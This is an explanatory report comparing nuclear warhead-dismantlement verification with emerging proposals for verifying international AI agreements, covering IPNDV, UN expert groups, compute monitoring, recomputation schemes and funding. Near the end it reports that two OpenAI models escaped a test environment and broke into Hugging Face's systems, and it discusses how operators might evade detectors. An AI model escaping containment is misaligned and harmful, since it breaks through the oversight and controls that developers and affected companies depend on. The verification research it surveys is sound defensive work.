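Before 2014, only a handful of countries had studied how to verify the dismantlement of a warhead. US State Department officials began planning a larger, informal group of countries in late 2013, according to the *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was then finishing *Innovating Verification*, which recommended building up a worldwide body of verification experts, and the two efforts merged. In December 2014, Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary responsible for arms control, announced that the State Department would lead IPNDV with NTI.

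### Who joined and who stayed outside

*International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), an account by Switzerland and the United States of the partnership's first ten years, lists 30 member states and the European Union. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are the only members with nuclear weapons. The others include American allies such as Australia, Japan and Poland, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria.

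Russia and China attended the first phase, from 2015 to 2017, as observers and did not join the second, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023). The partnership therefore lacks the two countries that the United States most wants to bring into a new arms control agreement. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea do not appear among the participants either.

Three working groups did most of the work in the first phase. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom chaired the group on the aims of monitoring, Australia and Poland chaired the group on inspections, and Sweden and the United States chaired the group on technology. Together, the groups wrote more than 50 working papers. Governments took turns hosting the main meetings, in cities from Oslo to Abu Dhabi. The ten-year account gives no budget.

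A disclaimer in the 2017 report states that the experts' views do not commit any government, legally or politically, in talks on present or future agreements. This probably made it easier for governments to take part, but it also left them free to ignore the results.

### The 14 steps

The experts on monitoring aims began with the whole life of a nuclear weapon. They concluded that dismantling weapons would lead to disarmament only if someone could also guarantee that no new weapons material was being made. They then concentrated on dismantlement and divided it into 14 steps, with the host making a declaration at each one:

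| Step | What happens | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The host takes the weapon off its missile or other delivery system and stores it at the base | Left to later phases |
| 3–5 | The weapon goes to long-term storage and then to the dismantlement plant | Left to later phases |
| 6 | The weapon waits in storage at the plant | Whether the container holds a nuclear weapon, using radiation measurements, records and a unique tag |
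| 7 | The host moves it to the dismantlement area | Whether the tag and seals are intact on arrival |
| 8 | Technicians take it apart | Whether the expected materials come out and nothing stays behind or leaves unseen |
| 9 | The host moves the parts to storage within the plant | Whether the same sealed containers arrive |
| 10 | The parts wait in storage at the plant | Whether the containers stay there, with repeat measurements from time to time |
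| 11–13 | The parts go to monitored storage elsewhere and then to a disposal or conversion site | Left to later phases |
| 14 | The host disposes of the material or converts it to civilian use | Whether the material can still return to weapons |

The sequence is a planning aid. The Australian foreign ministry's *Concepts for multilateral verification of reductions in nuclear weapons* explains that the actual steps would depend on how each country runs its weapons programme.

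The first phase dealt with steps 6 to 10, because the partners considered dismantlement among the most important and technically difficult parts of disarmament to verify. They assumed that the weapon would always be in a sealed container when inspectors were near it, and that no inspector would watch technicians take it apart. Inspectors would instead search the empty dismantlement area, monitor its exits while the technicians worked, measure the containers that came out and then search the area again. The experts accepted that these checks could not give complete certainty that no material had gone missing, so inspectors would have to build confidence from many indirect observations.

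The most difficult measurements come at steps 6 and 8, where high explosive is even harder to confirm inside a container than uranium. The technology group listed three methods that somebody still had to develop:

- detecting explosive in a closed container without wiping its surface for traces or damaging it
- showing that a container holds more than an agreed mass of explosive
- measuring the isotopes and minimum mass of uranium without firing neutrons or other radiation into it

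The later Idaho experiments with mock explosive address the first of these problems. Inspectors could take simpler measurements with ordinary equipment, such as a container's weight and centre of gravity, but the host would probably treat both as secret.

A treaty with many members needs the same rules for everyone, but every weapons plant has a different layout and different secrets. The inspection group worked on this problem, which two-country exercises could mostly avoid. The group proposed a common protocol that would set the aims of inspections and list the permitted methods. The inspecting body would then negotiate a separate agreement for each plant, covering details such as which areas inspectors could enter. An executive body set up by the treaty would approve each agreement.

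In 2017 the partnership concluded that existing ideas for technology and procedures "should make possible" dismantlement under multilateral monitoring, though "tough challenges remain". The evidence for this was mostly analysis on paper. On 27 June 2017 members of the three groups talked through steps 6 to 10 in a one-day exercise, which IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* describes. They had assumed throughout that the host would cooperate fully and keep to the agreement. Dishonest hosts had easily fooled inspectors in Field Test 34, so a conclusion that assumes an honest host leaves out much of what verification is for. IPNDV also acknowledged that its measurement options still needed testing in practice.

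### From working papers to an invented country

In the second phase, in 2018 and 2019, the partners turned to exercises and equipment demonstrations. New working groups covered weapons declarations, reductions and technology, and France and Germany held their first NuDiVe exercise. CBRNE Central reports that 89 representatives of 24 countries, along with the European Union, met in Ottawa in December 2019 to review the results. The partnership published its summary, *Moving from Paper to Practice in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, in January 2020.

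The third phase, which began in 2020, relied on an imaginary nuclear-armed state, which is called Country X in the programme of work and Ipindovia in later scenarios. Experts can discuss the size of this state's arsenal and the layout of its bases in detail without any member disclosing its own.

In June 2021, more than 40 experts from 13 countries spent four days online practising how to monitor the removal of a warhead from a truck-mounted intercontinental missile and its transfer to storage. The exercise covered the start of the 14-step sequence, a part the first phase had left out. Separate teams studied inspections from the inspectors' and the host's points of view.

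After two years, the partners reorganised around two possible agreements. One group works out how Ipindovia could show that it is reducing its arsenal from 500 warheads to zero. Another looks at how it could show that it is keeping to a limit of 500. A third group considers questions common to both agreements, such as how much confidence inspectors would gain or lose by replacing one measure with another. A fourth assesses equipment.

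The limit of 500 is a useful addition because it resembles agreements that governments have signed. It would not require Ipindovia to dismantle anything, so inspectors would have to count warheads that remained in service, and Ipindovia would have more reason to hide how and where it kept them.

Switzerland and the United States wrote in May 2024 that the partnership had identified "a substantial toolkit" for verifying reductions and limits, but that both the concepts and the technology needed more work. The third phase was due to finish at the end of 2025, and the partners hoped to begin a fourth in early 2026.

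The partnership still has political support in Europe. In its *EU Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2026), delivered in Geneva on 6 August, the EU says it continues to back the work but does not mention a fourth phase. The current American role is less clear. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), submitted to the United Nations in October, the United States expressed support for better disarmament verification but did not mention the partnership, which it had founded.

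### The United Nations groups

Some governments wanted a larger role for international institutions. At the 2022 NPT review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, asked for the IAEA to help develop verification methods and for a standing committee to monitor disarmament by the nuclear-armed states. The conference ended without an agreed document.

Meanwhile, the United Nations had been using small groups of governmental experts to study subjects and report to the General Assembly. The first group on disarmament verification met in 2018 and 2019 and considered how verification could help disarmament advance. The General Assembly asked for the second to have up to 25 participants, fairly balanced by region and gender. The group was due to hold four week-long sessions in Geneva in 2021 and 2022, but it first met in 2022 and finished on 19 May 2023. Its members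 served in a personal capacity, according to Open Nuclear Network, whose director Andreas Persbo took part.

Both groups adopted their reports by consensus, according to the Vienna Group of Ten. The United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* covers the second group's discussions of concepts, training and other support for countries with little expertise, and a possible group of scientific and technical experts. The EU regards the report as evidence of broad agreement among experts on many political, technical and operational questions. But the experts served in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not commit their governments to accept an inspection.

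The proposal for a scientific group went further than the earlier expert groups' reports. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted the resolution *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (UN General Assembly, 2024) by 164 votes to 1, with one abstention. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the idea, as Biontino explains in *UN Committee Adopts Verification to Advance Nuclear Disarmament* (2024). Brazil and Norway then proposed a resolution to create the group, with 21 members serving in a personal capacity. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in autumn 2025 by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), and the Assembly later adopted it. The United States voted against it, objecting to the group's "extensive costs" when money was short.

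The new group resembles the Group of Scientific Experts, which prepared the test-ban network from 1976. Both brought specialists together when there was no treaty to verify. But the seismologists could test their design every day, because earthquakes produced signals that any country could record and share. The new group has no comparable way to test its work, because no government will lend a warhead to a committee of 21 people from different countries.

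### What members gained, and what critics object to

The partnership has most clearly benefited countries without nuclear weapons. Their experts have worked through the dismantlement process alongside American, British and French specialists, and they now share a set of terms for it. NTI credits the partnership with creating a dedicated community of diplomatic, technical and policy experts, and counts more than 50 analytical reports and 300 other resources on its website. NTI helped found the partnership, so its assessment is not independent.

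Other organisations are also training people in these countries. In April 2026 the University of the Western Cape held a workshop on disarmament verification in Cape Town with VERTIC and an African research network, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Andreas Persbo Speaks at Cape Town Workshop on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. Mayhew and colleagues describe another, Swiss-funded workshop where 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers from every UN region practised negotiating checks on warheads. These events show that interest extends well beyond the nuclear-armed states, although the partnership may not be responsible for them.

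Secrecy limited what the members could learn from one another. The 2017 report uses "nuclear weapon" with no specific technical meaning, since a precise definition could give away design information. American and British laboratories cannot share with Brazil or Norway what they learn from real warheads. The partnership could therefore compare types of equipment and practise procedures, but it could not show all its members that an instrument recognises a real weapon.

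Officials who took part have generally praised the experience. María Antonieta Jáquez of Mexico's foreign ministry called the partnership "a very good space" for dialogue between countries with and without nuclear weapons. The German ambassador Michael Biontino said participants had different philosophies of disarmament but agreed that it needs effective verification. Both comments appear in the partnership's own report, and the partnership had little reason to publish criticism of itself.

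Egypt has been more sceptical. It voted for the new scientific group, but its delegate warned that nuclear-armed states could use the discussion as an "additional pretext to delay" disarmament, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate argued that national experience and the IAEA could already meet the need, and that disarmament lacks political will. The argument about existing capacity is hard to reconcile with the technology group's list of missing methods, or with the lack of an information barrier that both host and inspector trust. The history of these programmes gives much more support to the argument about political will.

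American diplomats made a similar point about politics when they explained their vote against the group. They blamed Russia and China for failing to engage in meaningful arms control, and said the obstacle to disarmament was not a shortage of conferences or working groups. Egypt, by contrast, holds all the nuclear-armed states responsible.

The EU agrees that verification cannot replace political decisions, but argues that governments must develop the means of verification before negotiations begin. The partnership's own members still describe unfinished concepts and technology, so the EU goes too far in claiming that the challenge is "no longer whether verification is feasible".

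Mayhew and colleagues recommend that governments keep supporting both the partnership and the UN work. One of them, Michael Edinger, used to work on the partnership at the State Department. Their case for preserving skills is reasonable while no talks are under way, but the skills are unevenly spread. American experts have spent a decade practising with allies and with countries that have no warheads to inspect. Russian and Chinese experts have not taken part in that work since 2017, so negotiators from the three countries would still have to settle many of the same questions among themselves.

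## What AI verification agendas took from nuclear research

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers published several long agendas for AI verification, most of which drew on nuclear precedents. The researchers acknowledge borrowing mainly from signed treaties and the IAEA's routine safeguards. The ideas in the agendas that most resemble warhead research, such as information barriers, seem to have come from cryptography and computer security instead.

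### Lessons from treaty history

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit made an early proposal, which Baker and colleagues describe as a high-level plan to verify rules on large-scale AI development by monitoring compute. Later agendas kept the idea of recomputation on a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides consider secure.

Scher and Thiergart built their report around three goals. An inspector should be able to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not part of a large training run, and confirm that a safety test examined the right model. They also list several tools whose development must start early, including data centres that both sides trust, chips that can only run finished models, and tamper-resistant processors that sit beside an AI chip and compare its memory with the declared work.

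In the Oxford report of July 2025, Harack and colleagues propose installing devices in a data centre's network that would commit the operator to a record of its traffic. Rival states would also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where software could check those records without showing them to either side. The proposal is meant to work even if developers can spread training across many small sites and even if a treaty covers military AI.

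The seven research priorities include testing whether the most skilled attackers could defeat "confidential computing", a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data and see only the result. Other priorities are to find out whether rivals could manufacture verification hardware together, and whether inspectors could monitor data centres that a military moves to undisclosed places.

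Both reports argue that better verification can bring about agreements, and both cite a 2017 study by Toivanen. Harack and colleagues use the INF Treaty as an example, which they say new ways of verifying missiles eventually made possible. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because Soviet leaders were dropping their objections to inspection at about the same time.

Harack and colleagues also take their standard of proof from that treaty. They quote the American secretary of state George Shultz, who testified in 1988 that no verification is 100 percent certain but that the treaty's "successive layers of procedures" made verification effective.

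Other writers have borrowed more directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods, each with historical precedents and an example of how a violator might evade it. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), copies language from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under which each party uses its own national technical means, such as satellites, and promises not to interfere with the other's. The language is easier to reuse than the verification method, because satellites that could count missile silos cannot detect what a data centre is computing.

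### The IAEA's two questions

Baker and colleagues are the most precise about what they borrowed. Their lead author had already written the 2023 study of nuclear verification, and the new report starts from the way the IAEA checks a state's declaration. The agency asks whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues revised this framework until positive answers to all its questions would logically prove that a party had not used large amounts of compute to break the rules. They ended up with four questions, which they call subgoals:

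| IAEA question | Question for AI | Cheating it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Is the declaration correct? | Did the operator really do the work it declared? | The operator reports training one model but trained another |
| (Added for AI) | Does the declared work obey the rules? | The operator openly declares a model that lacks a required approval and hopes nobody notices |
| Is the declaration complete? | Did known data centres do any undeclared work? | The operator fits a secret training run in between declared jobs |
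| Is the declaration complete? | Are there undeclared data centres? | The state hides chips at a secret site |

The changes reflect a difference between plutonium and chips. An inspector who has weighed plutonium and sealed it in a store knows that it isn't in a weapon. But a chip that the inspector has counted can switch from permitted to banned work within hours, so a declaration has to cover how chips are used as well as where they are.

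Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks to answer the four questions. Three are technical and use security features inside the chips, taps on the network, or sensors that measure things like electrical power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies, and interviews with staff. Each layer should be able to answer all four questions by itself.

AI verification agendas also borrow smaller IAEA practices. The agency checks a plant's design, sometimes during construction, for hidden rooms or pipes, and inspectors could check data centres for hidden rooms in the same way.

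The whistleblower and interview layers need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems:

- **Chips.** Existing security features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification.
- **Network taps.** Researchers still need a method that can confirm, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster ran only the declared job.
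- **Sensors.** Inspectors would need to know how much power a declared job should use. They would also need tests for code and data that an operator designed to fool a partial re-run.

In early 2025 most of these problems were receiving little or no work.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes the most systematic approach to borrowing. The paper goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and looks for an AI counterpart to each. It discusses three in detail:

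- **A database of public information.** The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build an AI version without permission from any government or company, so Krawec rates its feasibility high.
- **Voluntary reporting.** States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, and AI companies could do the same. Krawec rates this medium because it depends on the companies' willingness.
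- **Inventory lists.** Nuclear plants must itemise their material. Data centres could itemise their chips, memory and networking equipment, but Krawec rates this low because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

A database of public information is the easiest nuclear verification tool to copy for AI, but it would probably provide the weakest evidence. The IAEA uses public information to check what states declare and what inspectors find. An AI database would have no compulsory declarations or inspections to compare with, and a secret training run might never appear in it.

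### Six ideas in their nuclear and AI forms

| Idea | Nuclear form | AI form | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inventories | States list nuclear material by type, amount and place | Operators list their chips and the work those chips did | A chip's use can change within hours |
| Chain of custody | Seals, tags and cameras follow a container | Serial numbers and spot checks follow chips from factory to destruction | Inspectors must track millions of objects for years |
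| Information barrier | A detector shows only pass or fail | A sealed cluster reports only match or no match | The cluster holds the secret itself |
| Managed access | Hosts shroud equipment and escort inspectors | Hosts escort inspectors and limit the data that leaves | Tampering matters more than what inspectors can see |
| Overlapping evidence | The IAEA compares declarations, inspections and outside information | Six layers each check the same claims | Most of the technical layers do not exist yet |
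| Red teams | Hosts try to cheat during a trial | Experts try to break the equipment and software | Outsiders can attack a design without any secret material |

The agendas tie four of these ideas to nuclear practice. Krawec takes the idea of inventories from the IAEA and attributes the agency's effectiveness to its habit of comparing different sources of information. Baker and colleagues cite the agency's tamper-evident cameras as a precedent for custody, and the escorts who accompanied arms control inspectors as a precedent for managed access.

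The information barrier has a different origin. Baker and colleagues take the terms "prover" and "verifier" from a 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, which introduced zero-knowledge proofs. Glaser, Barak and Goldston later adapted such proofs to warheads. AI and warhead verification are therefore similar here partly because both borrowed from cryptography. The AI agendas likewise took red teams from computer security, although the hosts in Field Test 34 played the same role in 1967.

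Of the methods taken from nuclear verification, chain of custody has to scale up the most. A warhead inspector follows one container through a plant, but an AI chip inspector would have to account for far more items. Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million of its leading AI chips in 2024. Checking a random sample makes the task more manageable. Suppose a factory has made 2 million chips and a state has secretly diverted 10,000 of them. If inspectors choose 600 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, there is about a 95 percent chance that the state will be unable to show them at least one.

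This depends on a complete list from the factory, which may not exist for chips already sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards are also less help with chips than with nuclear material, which gives off radiation they can detect.

Under New START, soft covers hid warheads from inspectors. Covers would be less useful in a data centre, because the secrets are in the data and a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is running. The host has more reason to worry that an inspector or a monitoring device will steal data or sabotage the machines. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit later with less risk.

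Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that more physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. It probably can, but states have found access the hardest thing to grant.

Overlapping verification layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch seven out of eight, but if one trick defeated all three, a violator who used it would escape them all. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but the network taps and the power sensors would probably both send their data to a trusted cluster for analysis, so a flaw in that cluster could disable both layers.

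Template measurement also has a close AI counterpart. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording the signals that chips give off during permitted work and investigating any later signals that look different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a current sensor clamped to the power supply of one AI chip. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches of forbidden training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways.

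The weak point was the reference recording. If the operator ran forbidden training during the inspector's recording, the detector could later miss hidden training. Warhead inspectors have the same problem if the host gives them a dummy as the reference object.

Kimpson did not test an operator who, like a red team, keeps adjusting the disguise until it beats the detector. In Field Test 34, the hosts' tricks with samples nearly always worked, which shows why such tests matter.

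### Recomputing a sample of a data centre's work

The information barrier is easiest to follow in an example. Suppose an operator declares that its data centre only answers users' requests, and does so with one approved model. A check that combines the design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* with a trusted cluster would work like this:

1. The operator declares its work and stores every request and response, along with the settings needed to repeat each calculation.
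2. A tap on the cable to the outside world turns all the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that do not reveal the data but change if the data changes. The tap sends the hashes to the inspector. A glass splitter with no electronics gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave.
3. The inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator delivers the matching records and the model's weights to a sealed cluster. The cluster hashes the records again, which shows whether the operator has altered them.
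5. The cluster runs the model on the recorded requests and compares the new responses with the old ones.
6. The cluster reports "match" or "no match" and releases nothing else.

The sealed cluster in steps 4 to 6 serves as the information barrier, because it takes in secret data and outputs only the verdict. The hashes in step 2 work more like seals on a container, showing that nobody has swapped the records since the traffic passed through the cable.

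If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in 1,000 is false, an inspector who makes 3,200 checks has a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false record. This chance doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic, so a busier data centre doesn't need a larger sample. But the figure assumes that the cluster detects every false record it examines. If it misses half of them, the chance of detection falls to about 80 percent. The inspector is also likely to miss rarer violations, since 3,200 checks have only about a 3 percent chance of finding a false record if one in 100,000 is false.

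An honest operator might also fail the test. AI models often choose their words partly at random, and chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible if the operator records the random settings, processes the same requests together and uses whole-number arithmetic.

If the results still don't match, the proposal is to ask the operator for an explanation, then investigate more closely, much as the IAEA sometimes recounts all the material at a plant. As a further step, the two sides could let the cluster release more than a yes-or-no answer. Model weights can take up terabytes, so a few extra kilobytes would not give away the model, although they might reveal a valuable algorithm.

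The sealed cluster could ease the dispute over authentication and certification. A warhead detector has to be taken to the warhead, inside the host's most sensitive buildings. Data can be moved, so the inspector's side can supply the computers and run them elsewhere. The operator's side can control the room around them, block radio signals and check that nobody leaves with a storage device. However, a failure would be more serious, because a faulty cluster could leak a working model, while a faulty warhead detector might reveal clues to a design.

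A match would show that the operator had reported the sampled work truthfully, but not that the work was allowed. The operator could also train a secret model and keep it inside the building. The tap does not directly prevent this, but it is meant to stop the results from getting out.

### What the agendas left out

Britain and Norway built an information barrier together, but the AI agendas mention joint design of equipment only as a possibility. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use identical, simple and openly published devices, "perhaps jointly developed", and take apart a random sample of them, as warhead researchers had also proposed. Harack and colleagues think that rivals might make some devices together in factories for less advanced chips, and list this as a question for research.

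Neither Baker and colleagues' list of open problems nor Harack and colleagues' seven research priorities includes role-played inspections. Baker and colleagues do call for pilot programmes and red teams, which would show whether equipment works and whether an expert can fool it. The nuclear dismantlement exercises also exposed problems between people, such as the quarrel between the Americans and the British over authentication.

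The recomputation scheme could lead to many similar disputes. The two sides would have to agree on whether the operator may reject a computer that the inspector supplies, who investigates a failed match, and how much extra information the cluster may then release. AI researchers could rehearse the scheme with a model that anyone can download instead of a secret one, much as Britain and Norway used a mock warhead.

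## Who organises and pays for AI verification research

AI verification is a very small field, so few people are available to build equipment or rehearse inspections. Amodo dates the field's start to 2020, when researchers from OpenAI, Google and several universities published a paper asking specialists in cryptography, hardware and computer security to help make claims about AI checkable. Barely 50 people worldwide were working on AI verification in 2026, even by optimistic measures, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

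Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, counts more narrowly. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), he estimates that about 15 full-time engineers work on fewer than a dozen projects, at most two of which have more than five full-time staff. He thinks the whole field has spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, on technical work aimed at international coordination. The upper figure, about $20 million in total, is close to the $18 million a year (not adjusted for inflation) that the Berkner panel recommended for seismic research in 1959.

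Milton wants the British government to pay for more of this work and admits he is "talking our own book", so he has a reason to present the field as small and open to newcomers. But Fist and colleagues, who don't build the equipment, also say the field is at an early stage and has no mature technology.

### What the projects have produced

Amodo's pilot in Sheffield tests whether a machine is only running a model, the simplest of the claims that Amodo hopes to make provable. The pilot combines taps on the network of a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips with DiFR, a method for checking a model's outputs by running the model again. The firm is also working on ways to hash network traffic, analyse power use and wipe a chip's memory.

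The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where it has fitted measuring equipment to racks of NVIDIA H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is stronger than in most of the nuclear exercises, because the American and British governments judged their own programme and nobody in the UK–Norway exercise was trying to cheat.

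The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit, ran a pilot evaluation with Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini model on questions that Google never saw, without AVERI seeing the model's weights. Hardware security features attested to what code was running, and Google could redact only agreed parts of it. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report. The pilot showed that both sides could keep their secrets during a real evaluation, but AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process.

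The broadest view of the research comes from a workshop on the Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD), held in San Francisco on 17 May 2026 alongside a computer security conference. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended, though many came from neighbouring fields and do not work on verification full-time. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that organised the event with the Center for AI Safety, summarises the state of each method in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026):

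- **Confidential computing.** Existing chips can prove that they are running the expected code and model. The proof depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, gives little protection against a skilled physical attack, and is usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** A data centre can prove mathematically that it ran a particular model, but at great cost. In *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois puts the usual overhead at more than 1,000 times the cost of simply running the model. Chen's group made the proofs ten times faster for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.
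- **Recomputation.** Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that copes with the small random differences between two runs of the same model.
- **Physical sensors.** Researchers had begun measuring the power signatures of AI chips to classify their work. The readings are coarse, which makes them less likely to leak secrets and probably more acceptable between rival states.

Workshop participants paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running, because current methods can nearly do it and companies have their own reasons to want it. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights. The prototype would also help Anthropic detect tampering by its own staff.

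A treaty would need much more than a prototype that works for an honest operator. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers what it would take to stop a data centre that is supposed to be running models from also training one. To be confident of slowing the hidden training substantially, inspectors would need at least one of the following:

- proofs that account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation
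- memory wipes every few minutes, so that a training run would keep losing its progress
- recomputation strict enough to cut the capacity for hiding data in the model's outputs below 0.01 percent

The essay's author, who wrote it for others in the field, knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds.

### Where the money comes from

Philanthropists support much of the effort to bring people into the field. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, helped organise the AViD workshop, whose organisers offered quick research grants afterwards. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, ran an incubator for people who wanted to found or join organisations working on these problems. The Institute for Progress offered $10,000 and help finding funders and staff to each winning proposal in a competition that covered verification. A reliable total for philanthropic spending cannot be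 calculated from the published accounts.

Grants of this size can pay for people and small experiments, but the hardware is expensive. According to Fist and colleagues, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a complete rack more than $3 million. They put the cost of an ideal cluster for prototypes at tens of millions, which could be more than the whole field has spent so far.

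Governments have much larger AI budgets, but they have spent little of that money on verifying international agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, is the most obvious institution for the work. It reports more than £15 million in grant funding for research on AI risks and solutions. It also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as intended. OpenAI's £5.6 million and other contributions took the fund above £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That research could make AI safer, but it wouldn't let one government check whether another was complying with an agreement.

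In October 2026 Britain announced £600 million of AI funding for purposes including biosecurity, cyber defences and research, according to Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Milton's highest estimate of total verification spending so far is 2.5 percent of that amount.

Fist and colleagues say no organisation anywhere has a mandate to make sure verification technology is ready if governments need it soon. The closest American institution is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, mostly to help the government understand and respond to advanced AI.

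In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese institutions founded a network for research on AI development and safety, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The network gives foreign researchers an obvious group to approach, but its launch is not evidence that China is funding verification equipment.

### The request of July 2026

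On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they asked the American government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

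The statement didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, and did not want a pause. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Experts told Nolan that no developer could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would move ahead.

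OpenAI and Anthropic have also officially endorsed the message that blindly accelerating AI development is dangerous, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The most detailed responses to the employees' request came from outside government. Fist and colleagues turned it into 23 recommendations, six of them on verification, and Milton used it to argue that Britain should build the tools. The United States and China had already agreed to official talks on AI after a summit in Beijing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but the employees had requested a development programme.

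The request means that AI verification researchers have public demand from the people whose work they would inspect, which most warhead verification researchers never had. But the statement was vague, and its signatories had not agreed on a rule that anyone could check.

### Nuclear forms and their AI counterparts

The AI field has rough equivalents of some of the organisations that did nuclear verification research. The largest gaps are in long-term public funding and joint work between rival governments.

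| Nuclear form | Nearest AI counterpart in late 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agency programme (Vela) | None; Fist and colleagues propose one at DARPA | No agency has taken responsibility for building complete systems |
| National laboratories | The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | They mainly test AI models and advise governments |
| University consortia | None on that scale; separate groups at Harvard, MIT, Illinois, Birmingham and elsewhere | No shared programme with steady funding and access to equipment |
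| Private convener (Nuclear Threat Initiative) | FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Safe AI Forum | No large founding gift devoted to verification |
| Multilateral partnership (IPNDV) | The international network of AI safety institutes | Its members compare ways of testing models, not ways of inspecting states |
| Joint experiment between rivals | None; the AVERI–Google audit is the closest | One company volunteered and no rival government took part |

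The university groups have much of the field's expertise. Seven of the eleven speakers listed in FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) worked at universities. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues drew on researchers from more than 20 institutions, including a centre for nuclear nonproliferation studies. These collaborations combine many kinds of knowledge, but a report or workshop doesn't provide the years of funding that let the Michigan consortium train students at the weapons laboratories.

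Political support for international cooperation between AI institutes has also weakened since the first AI safety summit in 2023. According to China Focus, the network that grew out of that summit dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after the United States renamed its own institute.

### Building and testing the tools

Fist and colleagues recommend an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry. It would decide which claims need checking and by when, give grants, share hardware and oversee construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Philanthropists could start it without the government, but Fist and colleagues want the government involved because it could persuade competing companies to cooperate and knows which checks diplomats might need.

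The most original part of their plan is a competition in which each team would get a small cluster that uses less than a megawatt, and money to develop verification equipment. The teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their chips, then win prizes for breaking the rules unnoticed or proving that another team had broken them. National AI institutes and companies could take part.

The competition would supply the role-played inspections missing from earlier AI agendas, and its hosts would be as free to cheat as those in Field Test 34. It would be easier to organise than a nuclear exercise, because the contestants would not need a warhead, a guarded building or permission to see military secrets. Organisers could start with smaller prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying a chip's workload from its power use, while they raise money for the full competition.

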